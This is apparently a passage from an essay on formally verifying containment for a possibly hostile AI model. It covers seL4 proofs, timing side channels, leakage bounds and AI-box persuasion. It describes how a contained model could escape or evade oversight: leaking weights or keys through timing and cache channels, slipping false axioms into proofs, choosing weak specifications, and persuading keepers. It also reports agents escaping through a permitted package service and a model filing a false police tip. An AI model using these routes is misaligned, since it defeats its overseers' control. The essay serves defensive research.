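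```
forms  = open input
income = secret input
if income > 50000 then forms = forms + 1
send the owner a bill for forms × 3
```

With five forms, the bill is $15 for an income of $20,000 and $18 for an income of $90,000. These two runs are enough to show that the equation does not hold. The program never copies the income into the bill, so a reviewer looking for copied data might well approve it, but the owner learns from the bill whether the customer earns more than $50,000.

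Ordinary testing would probably catch this version too. A malicious author could make it much harder to catch by adding the extra form only when the income is exactly $73,214. If the program accepts any 32-bit number as an income, a million random tests have about a one in 4,300 chance of including that value. An attempted proof would still fail, because the bill would still depend on the income.

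A vault cannot satisfy noninterference between the model and the outside world, because its keepers want answers that depend on what the model computes. They can instead require a weaker property called intransitive noninterference, which allows the model to influence the outside only through a particular intermediary, such as the program that checks the format of answers in RAND's design.

### The separation kernel

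The simplest way to keep two programs from influencing each other is to run them on separate computers with no cable between them. In *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (1981), John Rushby proposed getting the same effect on one machine with a separation kernel, a small piece of software that divides a computer into compartments that behave like separate computers, connected only by a few known wires. The kernel works the same way whichever compartment holds secrets, and the designer protects them by choosing where to put the wires. If the only wire from the model's compartment leads to a checking program, and only the checking program has a wire to the network, every message from the model to the network has to go through the checker.

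Rushby also proposed a way to verify such a kernel. Engineers remove the permitted wires from their model of the system and then prove that each compartment behaves exactly as it would on its own computer. Any influence that remains between two compartments must be a fault in the kernel. SRI International (2025), the American research institute where Rushby later worked, still lists this "proof of separability" among its specialities.

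A typical fault might occur when compartments take turns on the processor. At the end of each turn, the kernel saves the contents of the registers, which are the processor's small working stores, and loads those of the next compartment. If the kernel fails to replace one 64-bit register, the next compartment can read whatever the previous one left there. At 100 handovers a second, this would leak 6,400 bits per second. A terabyte of weights would take about 40 years to leak at that rate, and a 256-bit key would take 0.04 seconds. The proof would fail at the handover, because the next compartment's behaviour would depend on a value that its own private computer would not contain.

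### What the seL4 proofs established

The best-known kernel with proofs of this kind is seL4, which researchers in Australia developed. It is a microkernel, which leaves most of an operating system's work, such as handling files, to programs that run outside it. Each program can use only the objects it holds permissions for, much as a model in Guillotine can use only its ports.

In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved the kernel's functional correctness, meaning that its code never does anything its specification doesn't allow. They wrote the specification at two levels, an abstract one describing what each operation does and a more detailed one describing how. They then proved that every step the C code can take matches a step permitted by the detailed specification, and that every step in the detailed specification matches one in the abstract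 specification, a relationship called refinement.

*AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and that the proof took 200,000 lines and 20 person-years. That is 23 lines of proof for each line of code. Part of the effort went into tools that later projects could reuse. Testing had found 16 bugs in the C code before verification started, and verification found another 144. The proof rules out entire classes of failure, such as the memory errors that attackers often use to take over a kernel.

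Functional correctness does not imply secrecy. The seL4 kernel lets two programs share memory if they both hold permission for it, so a badly configured system could leak a secret while the kernel worked exactly as specified.

A specification can also look harmless even though some program that correctly implements it leaks secrets. Suppose a specification allows an operation to return either 0 or 1, and leaves the choice to the programmer. Code that always returns 0 meets the specification, but so does code that returns one bit of a secret key. Researchers had to remove choices of this kind from the parts of seL4's specification that a program could observe before they could prove that seL4 kept secrets.

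Toby Murray and colleagues completed that work in *seL4: From General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement* (2013). They proved a form of intransitive noninterference for the kernel's C code, which had grown to 8,830 lines. If the administrator sets up the permissions as the theorem requires, information can pass between compartments only along the permitted routes. The proof was much easier because they could prove the property for the specification and use the earlier refinement proof to extend it to the code.

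The 2013 proof also required a change to the seL4 kernel. An ordinary kernel gives a program's unused processor time to other programs that are ready to run, so one program can signal to another by being busy or idle. The modified kernel instead gives each compartment fixed turns that it cannot lend or extend. This wastes some processor time, as Lampson's masking would. Both seL4 proofs assume that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and a small amount of low-level code work correctly, and the 2013 proof does not cover leaks through hardware timing.

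Practical tests have also been encouraging. Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity* recounts how flight-control software built with formal methods for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, withstood attacks by expert hackers. In one test on a helicopter whose computer ran seL4, the attackers began with full control of a less important compartment and could not reach the flight controls from there. A hostile model in a vault would also begin inside a compartment, but it might have much more time than the hackers did.

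### Cheaper proofs

At seL4's rate, one person verifies about 435 lines of code a year. Verifying an ordinary operating-system kernel of ten million lines would take about 23,000 person-years, so designers who want proofs have had to keep the critical software very small. RAND takes this approach in its design for a secure data centre.

Better tools have reduced the work somewhat. In the programming language Dafny, the programmer writes specifications alongside the code and an automated solver looks for the proof. When the solver gets stuck, the programmer has to supply hints. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) acknowledges that most software developers have never learned the logic this requires, and proposes a tool that uses language models to write the hints.

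By late 2026 AI could do most of the work on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many varied inputs to see whether any makes it crash. It turned each test into a specification that no input could cause a crash, which Claude then had to prove. The proofs total about 180 million lines, some 900 times the length of the 2009 seL4 proof, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

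These proofs establish much less about each program than the seL4 proofs do about the kernel. They cover 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test feeds data into a library. They show that, for inputs under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the full conditions). A library could meet this standard and still return wrong answers. The proofs also assume a particular model of the Linux operating system and of RISC-V, a processor design that few data centres use. However, they apply to the compiled instructions, so they do not depend on a compiler translating the source code correctly.

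Even this modest property would be valuable for the software behind a vault's inward diode. A proof that no message can cause a memory error would rule out one of the main ways a message could take over the receiving computer, though poisoned data could still get through.

One of RAND's research centres has funded a trial of AI-assisted proof on more demanding code. In *High Voltage*, the security company Galois and its partner Math, Inc. set out to verify about 1,200 lines of WireGuard, software that encrypts traffic between computers. These lines handle how two computers agree on their keys, and the companies aim to prove that the code follows its protocol and has no memory errors. At seL4's rate, this would take one person almost three years. The trial is a useful complement to Anthropic's project because the code is already part of Linux and the proof is meant to show much more than that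 the code won't crash.

Operators who distrust their own model could in principle still let it write the proofs, because a sound checker rejects an invalid proof whoever wrote it. But they could not safely let the model choose the specification, because it might choose one that allows its preferred escape route.

### Treating the AI as a source of any action

The seL4 proofs concern a kernel that can run any program. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) applies a similar approach to an agentic framework, the software that turns an AI model's output into actions such as reading a file or calling a tool. The framework is ordinary code, so engineers can prove properties of it that nobody can currently prove of a neural network.

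The proof makes no assumptions about the AI's goals or intelligence. In Dafny, the AI is a procedure that contains no code and is specified only to return some action from a fixed set. The proof therefore has to hold for every action in the set at every step, whether a harmless model, a hostile one or a random number generator chooses it. Programmers call this kind of arbitrary choice "havoc".

At each step, the framework starts in a state *s*, receives an action *a* from the AI, produces an outside effect *e*, and moves to a new state *s*′. A safety policy is a rule about these four things. For example, the policy might be that the framework reads only files in the agent's own folder. If the AI requests a file from elsewhere, the framework refuses, and the effect for that step is "nothing happened".

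The theorem is that every outside effect obeys the policy, whatever sequence of actions the AI chooses. It rests on two assumptions:

- **Refinement.** Every step that the framework can take matches a step in a simpler abstract model, and a safe step in the abstract model always corresponds to a safe step in the framework. Dafny proves this, and also proves that the abstract model is safe for every sequence of actions.
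- **Effect exclusivity.** The AI has no way to affect the outside world except through the framework's fixed set of actions. The proof takes this for granted, so engineers have to establish it by other means.

The proof follows the framework one step at a time. The framework and the abstract model start in matching states. Whenever the AI returns an action, refinement guarantees that the abstract model can respond to the same action with a matching step. Any run of the framework therefore has a matching run of the abstract model. Every step of the abstract model's run is safe, so every step of the framework's run is safe too. Effect exclusivity then extends this conclusion from effects in the model to effects in the world.

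### The PocketFlow test

Moon and Varshney tried this on PocketFlow, a very small agentic framework, with an interface of four action types. Under the policy, the agent could read files only within its workspace, call only the tools on an approved list, and take no more than a set number of steps.

AI did most of the verification work. A seven-stage system built on Claude models explored the code, wrote the specification and the proof, and repaired the proof when Dafny rejected it. An AI with access to the code might write a specification that just described what the code did, and the code would trivially satisfy it. Moon and Varshney therefore added an information barrier, so the stage that wrote the safety property had access to the framework's interface but not its code.

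Before the final proof attempt, each specification had to pass three checks:

1. It had to be valid Dafny.
2. A version of the proof with most of its content removed had to fail, since otherwise the specification demanded almost nothing.
3. A version with a plausible mistake added had to fail as well.

Moon and Varshney ran the system on two workflows, each with and without the barrier. One was an agent that read files, and the other was an agent that looked up documents to help it answer questions. Every specification passed the three checks, and Dafny completed every proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through a workflow. They then had Dafny translate the verified code into Python and gave the resulting program both permitted and forbidden actions. It carried out only the permitted ones.

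However, one of these successes was partly empty. The template for the safety property had a place to record tool calls and a list of approved tools, but nothing for documents. In the run with the barrier, the AI recorded each document as a tool call, so the rule about approved tools worked as a rule about approved documents, despite its name. Without the barrier, the AI noticed that the template did not fit and left the record of tool calls blank. The rule that every recorded call must be to an approved tool was then true only because there were no recorded calls.

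All three checks missed this because they examined a different part of the proof. Dafny missed it too, because the statement was true. Moon and Varshney recommend also checking that each record can contain something before relying on a rule about it. The mistake showed no sign of hostile intent and occurred in a specification with only three rules. A person could probably have spotted it by reading the specification carefully, but this would be much harder for a framework with dozens of action types.

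The test also covers only four action types, far fewer than most commercial frameworks offer, and each additional type requires more proof. Dafny relies on an automated solver, which is a much larger program than the small checkers Kleppmann describes, and a bug in the solver could lead it to accept a false statement. Moon and Varshney include the Dafny verifier and compiler in their trusted computing base, along with the policy, the mapping between the framework and its abstract model, and the small piece of code that turns the AI's output into an action.

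### What lies outside the theorem

Moon and Varshney list several things the theorem does not cover. An agent might call Python directly, or have access to files or the network outside the framework. The Python runtime, the operating system or the hardware might have a fault. The abstract model leaves out timing, side channels and concurrency problems. Moon and Varshney recommend running the framework inside an ordinary sandbox to limit the damage from such faults.

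The theorem also does not cover the meaning of what the AI writes. A rule can specify where a message goes and how long it is, but truthfulness and manipulation depend on how a reader would interpret the message, so they are left to training and monitoring.

A proof about a container may also fail to cover what permitted requests do outside it. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped through a package service that they had permission to use. Even if a verified framework had limited them to that service, they could have exploited a flaw in it with requests that obeyed the policy. To prevent this, the engineers would have had to verify the service too, or restrict the requests so that none could trigger the flaw.

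### Why capability doesn't weaken the guarantee

A test of an AI's behaviour can become obsolete when a more capable model arrives, because the new model may find a strategy the old one didn't. The containment theorem still holds, because a more capable model chooses from the same set of actions and the proof covers every choice from that set. For example, if the framework blocks reads of files outside the workspace, it blocks them whatever plan the request is part of.

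Moon and Varshney extend this argument to the gap between the abstract model and the running program. They correctly note that this gap is a property of ordinary code, so it does not widen as the AI improves, and engineers can inspect and repair it. But a more capable AI is more likely to find an existing gap. The theorem remains true, but its assumption of effect exclusivity may become more likely to fail in practice. Smaller and simpler software underneath the framework would make that failure less likely, which is a good reason to combine this approach with a kernel like seL4.

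The guarantee is strong only if the set of allowed actions is narrow. If an approved tool runs any command the agent gives it, the agent can delete files or contact other computers while still obeying the rule about approved tools. The proof is still valid, but it guarantees very little. Moon and Varshney write, "An agent that cannot issue an action cannot succeed at it." This applies to useful actions too. An agent that can only read files in one folder will not leak the rest of the disk, but it also can't fix a program on that disk.

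Designers of a narrow interface have to list the actions the AI may take rather than those it may not. When Claude sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police, its instructions prohibited several actions but didn't mention submitting forms. With a verified interface that offered only reading and searching, Claude could not have submitted a form unless someone had deliberately added that action.

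A vault can use a much narrower interface than most commercial agents do. Its framework might allow the model only one outward action, which is to send an answer of at most 2,000 characters to the release zone. Engineers could then prove that the framework never sends a longer message, uses a different destination or exceeds the daily limit, but the model could still write anything within those 2,000 characters.

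## Where do the proofs stop?

A proof that a vault's software never sends more than 2,000 characters does not cover a processor that leaks other information while the software runs, or a transmitter hidden in the wall. Researchers are closing some of these gaps, but others will remain however good the proofs become.

### Spectre and the missing clock

Proofs about software usually rely on the processor's instruction set, which lists the instructions a program can use and what each one does to the computer's memory. This description omits how long each instruction takes and the hardware added to make processors faster, some of which works by guessing.

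When a program reaches a decision before the necessary data has arrived, the processor guesses the outcome and starts the work that would follow. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results and takes the other path. Designers believed that these discarded steps did not affect security because they leave the program's memory unchanged.

*Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) showed that this belief was false. The discarded steps leave traces in the cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. Another program can detect those traces by timing its own work. Kocher and colleagues used this to read a victim program's entire memory, including its secrets, and confirmed the weakness in processors from Intel, AMD and makers of ARM chips.

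Suppose a program holds a public list of 16 numbers, with a secret stored just after it. Anyone may request a number by its position, and the program refuses any position above 16. An engineer proves that the program never returns anything from outside the list. This theorem is still true on a vulnerable processor, but the processor may read the secret while guessing that a request for position 17 will pass the check. The read leaves a trace in the cache that can reveal the secret through differences in timing. A more careful proof could not have ruled this out, because the engineer's mathematical model did not include timing.

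The seL4 proofs "are quiet on timing channels", as *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) notes, so Spectre did not refute them. An operator who had heard only that seL4 was proved to keep secrets would have been badly misled about whether it could leak them through timing.

### Time protection

Operating systems already stop one program from reading another's memory. Ge, Yarom and colleagues (2018), in *Time Protection*, argued that they should also stop one program from affecting another's speed. Their method applies to every piece of hardware state that two compartments share:

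1. The operating system divides the large caches, so that each compartment has its own region.
2. The small caches and the guessing machinery inside a processor core are too small to divide. The operating system resets them whenever one compartment hands over to the next.
3. Resetting takes longer if the previous compartment has written a lot of data, so its duration could carry a message. The operating system therefore waits for a fixed time before the next compartment starts. If a reset takes between 10 and 50 microseconds, for example, the wait always lasts at least 50.
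4. Each compartment gets its own copy of the kernel, because even shared code leaves traces in a cache.

This worked well in tests on Intel and ARM processors, but neither offered a way to reset everything, so some channels stayed open.

Proving that the method works looks hopeless at first, since manufacturers do not publish exactly how long each step takes. Heiser, Klein and Murray (2019), in *Can We Prove Time Protection?*, found a way round this. Let *m* be all the hardware state that can affect a compartment's next step, and let the duration of that step be

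*t* = *f*(*m*),

where *f* is some fixed function that nobody needs to know. If the other compartment cannot change *m*, it cannot change *t*, whatever *f* is. The problem of time becomes a problem about who can change which piece of hardware state, and the existing seL4 proofs already handle problems of that kind.

The argument depends on three assumptions about the hardware: it provides enough ways to divide and reset its state, these work correctly, and together they cover everything that affects timing. Spectre gives reason to worry that the third assumption is false.

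Better hardware has made the assumptions more plausible. Researchers added a reset instruction to an open-source processor. The instruction closed all the timing channels they knew of and increased the processor's silicon area by 0.4%. In *fence.t.s* (2024), Wistoff, Heiser and Benini then closed the channels they measured on a faster, more complicated core.

Buckley and colleagues proved that if the kernel and hardware meet certain requirements, no compartment can learn anything about another through timing. The proof covers one processor core at a time and compartments that never communicate. They also repeated an attack through shared kernel code, in which one program sent a 0 or a 1 and another measured a delay. Each measurement revealed about 0.0096 bits. At 100 measurements a second, a channel this weak could still pass a 256-bit key in about four and a half minutes. When each compartment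 had its own copy of the kernel, the leak fell to the level of statistical noise.

Trying to write a proof also exposed a mistake that testing had missed. The copies all have to share some kernel data, and Ge and colleagues had tried to protect it by loading all of it into the cache at every handover. Buckley and colleagues realised that no sequence of ordinary reads reliably puts a cache into a known state unless the manufacturer reveals the rule that determines what the cache discards.

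Sison (2026) reports in *Where are we with Time Protection?* that the team was still proving time protection for seL4's abstract specification in September 2026, and would then have to extend the result to the C code. A vault would also need communication between compartments, and the team had not yet verified any form of it.

One-way communication is hard to enforce on a shared machine. Information can flow backward even when one compartment writes to an area of memory and the other only reads it, an arrangement that resembles a data diode. Reading can push the writer's data out of a cache, and the writer may notice the resulting delay. Copying the data between separate areas closes this backward channel but adds roughly 19–34% overhead for each page of memory. A fibre with no return strand avoids the problem.

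### Proving the processor itself

Engineers can also replace the assumption about the processor with a proof. In *Granite*, Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala (2026) verified the circuit design of a small processor that, like those vulnerable to Spectre, runs instructions before it is clear whether they are needed. They proved that its cycle-by-cycle timing depends only on a published list of factors, such as which memory addresses a program uses and which branches it takes. A program whose secrets don't affect anything on that list therefore cannot leak them through timing, even by an undiscovered route.

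They combined this result with a proof about an encryption program to get a single theorem covering both the software and the circuit. Nobody has to trust the instruction set any more, because it is a step inside the proof.

The processor supports only a few instructions and runs one task at a time, so it is much simpler than anything in an AI data centre. Small processors can have timing leaks too. *VeriCHERI* (2024) describes a formal check that found a leak in one, through which an attacker could learn two bits about any protected memory address.

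The new theorem doesn't cover power consumption or physical access. It also applies only to a circuit design, so somebody still has to establish that the factory built that circuit and nothing else. Each such advance moves the unproved assumption further down, from the instruction set to the circuit and then to the factory.

The hardware gap is serious for a vault when the model shares a chip with the software that guards it. Operators can avoid most of the danger by running the two on separate machines, even without a complete proof. They would still have to deal with physical emissions and with whatever the cable between the machines carries.

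### How much an answer reveals

A vault that answers questions cannot satisfy noninterference, so its designers must allow some release of information. In *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands study systems that release secret information on purpose. Their main concern is whether an attacker can misuse the release mechanism to extract more than its designers intended. The designers therefore have to specify what the system may release, who may release it, where in the system and when. A vault's keepers can specify the last three precisely, but specifying what a useful answer may contain is much harder.

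They can at least bound how much information it contains. Quantitative information flow is the branch of theory that measures such leaks, and one of its measures starts from the attacker's chance of guessing a secret in a single try. Before seeing any output, the attacker guesses the likeliest secret, so the chance of success is

V = max *p*(*x*),

where *p*(*x*) is the probability that the secret is *x*. Now suppose the system gives one of *k* possible answers. For each answer *y*, the attacker guesses whichever secret is likeliest given that answer, and the overall chance of success is

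V′ = Σ max *p*(*x*, *y*),

with one term for each answer. The probability that the secret is *x* and the answer is *y* cannot exceed the probability that the secret is *x*. No term can therefore exceed V, and since there are *k* terms,

V′ ≤ *k* × V.

The leak in bits is log₂(V′/V), which is at most log₂ *k*. A yes-or-no answer leaks at most one bit, so it can at most double the attacker's chance.

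In *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues discuss the Miracle Theorem, which extends the bound to attackers who want only part of the secret or an approximate value, or who get several tries. The bound holds whatever the attacker knew beforehand. A defender can therefore use it without guessing who the attacker is.

But the effect of doubling a chance depends on how large it was to begin with. Ten yes-or-no answers raise the chance of guessing a random 256-bit key from 2⁻²⁵⁶ to at most 2⁻²⁴⁶, which is still negligible. If the secret is whether the keepers plan to shut the model down next week, and an outsider thinks the chance is 50%, one answer can make the outsider certain.

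Alvim and colleagues give an example in which the leak stays the same size and only the attacker's goal changes. A system stores 1,000 random 10-bit passwords and reveals one user's password, chosen at random. For an attacker who wants the whole list, the chance of success rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰, a negligible improvement. For an attacker who needs only one password, from any user, it rises from one in 1,024 to certainty. Both chances rise by a factor of 1,024, so the leak is 10 bits in both cases.

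They therefore also measure leakage as the difference V′ − V, the extra money an attacker can expect to make. This is closer to what a defender cares about, but it requires the defender to estimate what each piece of information is worth to an attacker, which the Miracle Theorem made unnecessary.

The bound is also very loose for ordinary text. A page of 2,000 characters, each chosen from 100 symbols, has 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, so it can carry about 13,300 bits. Like a limit on the data rate, the bound therefore protects the weights much better than it protects a key.

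A more basic limitation is that every measure of this kind concerns only what an outsider learns about a secret. A program that ignores all its inputs and always prints "Open the door" leaks zero bits and satisfies noninterference, but someone who reads this may still open the door. A hostile model could likewise write dangerous advice that reveals nothing about its weights or its operators' plans.

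This is probably a vault's most serious gap, because better engineering cannot close it. The keepers can reduce the number of possible answers, but any useful answer will still affect what someone does.

### Rice's theorem and the harm checker

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that no program can inspect everything a model intends to do and block only what is harmful. A journal published the paper in 2021, and people now often cite its title as an argument against containers in general.

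Their proof builds on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no procedure can do this correctly for every program. If a checker H could, someone could use it to write a program D that takes the text of any program and runs H to determine whether that program stops when given its own text. D then runs for ever if H's answer is yes, and stops if it is no. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H's answer says it will do. H is wrong about D, so a checker that is correct for every program cannot exist.

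Rice's theorem generalises this. Take any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property. (The property has to concern behaviour. Anyone can count the lines in a program.)

Alfonseca and colleagues apply the same reasoning to harm. They suppose that a checker, Harm, can tell for every program and input whether running the program would harm people. They then take any program T with any input I, and construct a new program:

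```
run T on input I
harm people
```

Running T harms no one, because T only calculates. The new program reaches its second line only if T stops, so it harms people exactly when T stops. Running Harm on the new program would therefore show whether T stops. No program can determine this for every T, so Harm cannot exist.

The proof is correct, but it does not show that any particular container fails. Alfonseca and colleagues call an AI containable only if some strategy blocks it whenever there is reason to predict harm and "allows it otherwise". The second condition is very demanding because the keepers must never block anything harmless. A container that blocks everything is safe, as is one that blocks whatever it cannot verify, and neither has to solve the halting problem. A cautious checker could reject the two-line program above for containing the instruction to harm people, without working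 out whether T ever stops.

A container also doesn't have to predict what the AI will do. The PocketFlow proof required analyzing the framework's code but not the AI, and people can prove things about a particular program even when the general problem is undecidable. The container can stop the AI after an hour, whether or not the AI would eventually have stopped by itself.

Another common reply is that a real computer has finite memory, so one could in principle run any program until it stops or repeats an earlier state. This is true but useless in practice, because even 300 bits of memory have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

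Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They acknowledge that formal verification works for restricted programs, but argue that such restrictions wouldn't work for a superintelligence, which must run arbitrary programs and take in the state of the world to help with epidemics or climate change. This is a good argument against verifying the AI itself, but a much weaker one against verifying the container, which can be simple even if the AI inside it is not.

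Even small programs can be hard to predict. A "busy beaver" is the program that writes the most symbols before stopping, among all programs of a given size for a very simple kind of computer. In 2016 nobody knew which five-state program was the busy beaver, because about 40 candidates had resisted analysis. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every remaining case, and a proof checker verified the result. People solved the problem for this size even though no single method can solve it for all sizes.

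The theorem does affect a vault that lets out programs written by the model. Its keepers can't have the most convenient kind of checker, one that accepts every harmless program and rejects every harmful one. They have to accept some mistakes, and they would be wise to reject some harmless programs rather than let harmful ones out. They could also require each program to come with a proof of a specific property, such as never using the network, and refuse any program without one. Computability is therefore only a minor limit on containers in practice.

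### Proofs about walls and people

Some researchers want to extend proof well beyond software. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argue that building advanced AI to satisfy proved requirements is the only way to guarantee control over it. They reason that even the most intelligent system "cannot prove a mathematical falsehood or do what is provably impossible", so a proof still holds against an adversary much cleverer than the people relying on the proof. In their view, people can model physical, digital and social systems precisely enough to set limits on what actions can occur. They argue that an AI nobody understands could still be useful, because its users could demand a proof of safety with every recommendation.

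They also hope to replace some opaque AI systems with code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes what he calls a toy example, a small neural network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool worked out the network's algorithm and wrote it as a Python program. The researchers then proved in Dafny that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data.

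David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a broader programme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A system of the kind they propose has three parts:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world.
- **A safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

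The guarantee can be a probability, such as a less than one-in-a-million chance of a particular harm. Developers would have to supply evidence for such a guarantee before using a system above some threshold of risk or capability, as the builders of other safety-critical systems already do.

The main objection is that the fields that matter most here, physics, chemistry and biology, lack a complete set of symbolic rules that a prover could apply to a real building. Even with such rules, engineers would have to measure the building's starting condition accurately enough for the proof to apply.

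A proof that the weights cannot leave the windowless room from the first section would need an accurate description of the wall, including anything a builder may have left inside it, and of the actual chips on the rack, which may differ from the ones ordered. It would also need a model of the technician, and no equation predicts whether that person will accept a bribe. An engineer could assume that the technician is honest, but then the proof would not establish one of the things the keepers most want to know.

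In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic makes a similar point about proposals that depend on modelling human biology. Hatfield-Dodds compares them to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and notes that scientists don't know what about 40% of human RNA does. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but doesn't think it can replace work on the safety of AI systems, partly because a developer who relied on it alone could not compete.

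Supporters reply that industry's slow adoption of formal methods is a poor guide to the future, because defenders may soon face much stronger adversaries and AI can help build the models as well as the proofs. They can also point out that engineers don't need a complete model to get a useful bound. A bridge designer can leave out much of the detail by assuming that the steel is weaker than tests suggest and the traffic heavier than anyone expects. A similarly pessimistic model might bound how much radio signal gets through a wall.

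This reply works much better for walls than for people, because a spy or a hostile model would look for whatever the designer forgot.

A simple inequality shows how much a doubtful model costs:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm if the model is right) + P(model is wrong).

Suppose a proof limits the first term to one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important. The total is then about 1%. A proof 1,000 times stronger would barely change it, while halving the chance of an omission would roughly halve it. An omission does not always lead to harm, so the true risk may be lower, but the proof doesn't show how much lower.

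The objection therefore means we can't hope to prove that a whole vault is safe. It is much weaker against narrower claims about software and circuits, because their designers wrote down the rules. Guaranteed safe AI may still be worth pursuing for the rest of the vault, because a written world model at least gives critics a list of assumptions to challenge.

### When proofs become cheap

The most obvious limit used to be the effort of writing proofs. In 2023, Buckley and colleagues put seL4's proofs at well over a million lines and thought they were probably the largest body of proof that people had ever constructed interactively.

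Such proofs also took a lot of work to maintain, because a small change could break hundreds of them. To prove time protection, the seL4 team first tried adding a running record of which memory addresses the kernel might touch to the specification. Many existing proofs relied on nothing changing at certain steps, but the new record did change at those steps. Sison counted more than 685 breakages still left after the team had repaired others. The team eventually chose a different approach that avoided most of them.

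AI has largely removed this limit. By late 2026, AI systems had written machine-checked proofs of famous open problems in mathematics, and Claude had written proofs about software libraries. AI can now easily do work like repairing 685 broken proofs, because the checker shows immediately whether each repair works. Tegmark and Omohundro predicted in 2023 that AI would make proofs routine, and that part of their case now looks much stronger.

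Proofs that take less work also reduce some of the other limits a little, because engineers can use more detailed models, including ones with a clock, and verify more of the software around a kernel. *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, 2026) reports that in July 2026 seL4's proofs still did not cover its start-up code, and that the work to cover several processor cores was in progress. Much of what remained to be done in these two areas was labour.

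No proof could have revealed Spectre if its model of the processor left out timing. People discovered Spectre by studying real processors, and they will probably find the next false assumption the same way. Keepers who save money on proofs could spend some of it on testing the hardware.

People also remain responsible for the specification, and even seL4's has a gap. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, explains that nobody had fully proved that the kernel's abstract specification delivers what the reference manual promises, so programmers who relied on the manual were relying on something slightly different from the theorem. One difficulty is a request that has to wait for another program, because many unrelated events may happen before the kernel replies. Sison expected to finish the proofs for some important cases soon.

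Trust in the checker matters more when the author of a proof may be hostile. A person who writes a proof in good faith is very unlikely to hit a flaw in the checker that makes a false statement pass. A hostile model might search for such a flaw and could hide its use among millions of lines that nobody will read. The model also supplies the proof file, and it might use a malformed one to take over the computer that checks it.

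The keepers can defend themselves fairly well. They can run two checkers written by different people on a dedicated machine, although Knight and Leveson's experiment is a reason not to treat the two as fully independent. They should also have the checker list every axiom, or unproved starting assumption, that the proof uses. A single false axiom can make anything provable, so a model that slipped one in would not need a flaw in the checker.

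AI now makes it practical to verify much more complicated software, but such software needs a longer specification. Reading the specification will then be the slowest part of verification, and a hostile model would benefit if the people guarding it stopped reading.

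## Can a sealed AI be useful without influencing the people outside?

Somebody will read or run whatever useful output a vault releases, so a hostile model can influence the world even if every barrier works.

The keepers can try to make themselves harder to persuade, or they can restrict what the model is able to send them.

### The AI-box games

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, devised a role-play to test whether people could simply refuse to let a boxed AI out. One person plays the AI and another plays a gatekeeper, who can release it by saying so. They exchange typed messages for at least two hours. Yudkowsky played the AI in the first two games and had to pay the gatekeeper if the AI stayed in. The stake was $10 in the first game and $20 in the second, which took place in July 2002.

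The rules of the AI box game leave the AI player with little except argument. According to *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, the AI player may not offer real bribes or make real threats, and a release counts only if the gatekeeper agrees to it knowingly and voluntarily. The gatekeeper has to keep talking for the full two hours.

The AI won three of the five games counted in *AI-Box Experiment*. Later players had mixed results. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, a forum member called Tuxedage reports one win as the gatekeeper and one as the AI. *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* describes a loss to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting.

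These results are weak evidence about real keepers. The five games were not a random sample, since every gatekeeper had agreed to play. Even in a random sample, three wins out of five would be compatible with any true success rate from about 15% to 95%. The players also kept the conversations secret, so nobody else knows what persuaded the gatekeepers who lost. A commenter in *Here's my theory on this particular AI-Box experiment* suspects that an AI player could win by asking the gatekeeper to consider the public's reaction to the result. A gatekeeper might reasonably choose to lose a game because news of the release could make people take the danger more seriously, but that would not be a good reason to release a real AI.

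Real keepers also have options that the game forbids. Another commenter would think about a plausible argument overnight and consult other people. But a real hostile model might be much more persuasive than a human volunteer, could offer real rewards, and could keep trying for years. The games show that some people will release a pretend AI when doing so costs them a few dollars and hurts nobody, but it's hard to infer much more from them.

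### Persuasion experiments

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provided much better evidence, from four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In conversations about British policy, AI models shifted people's agreement with a proposal by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted it by about 8, even though they had chosen the topics and prepared for hours. After coaching that let them practise against the AI, they shifted it by about 10. In another experiment, an AI persuaded people to give about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

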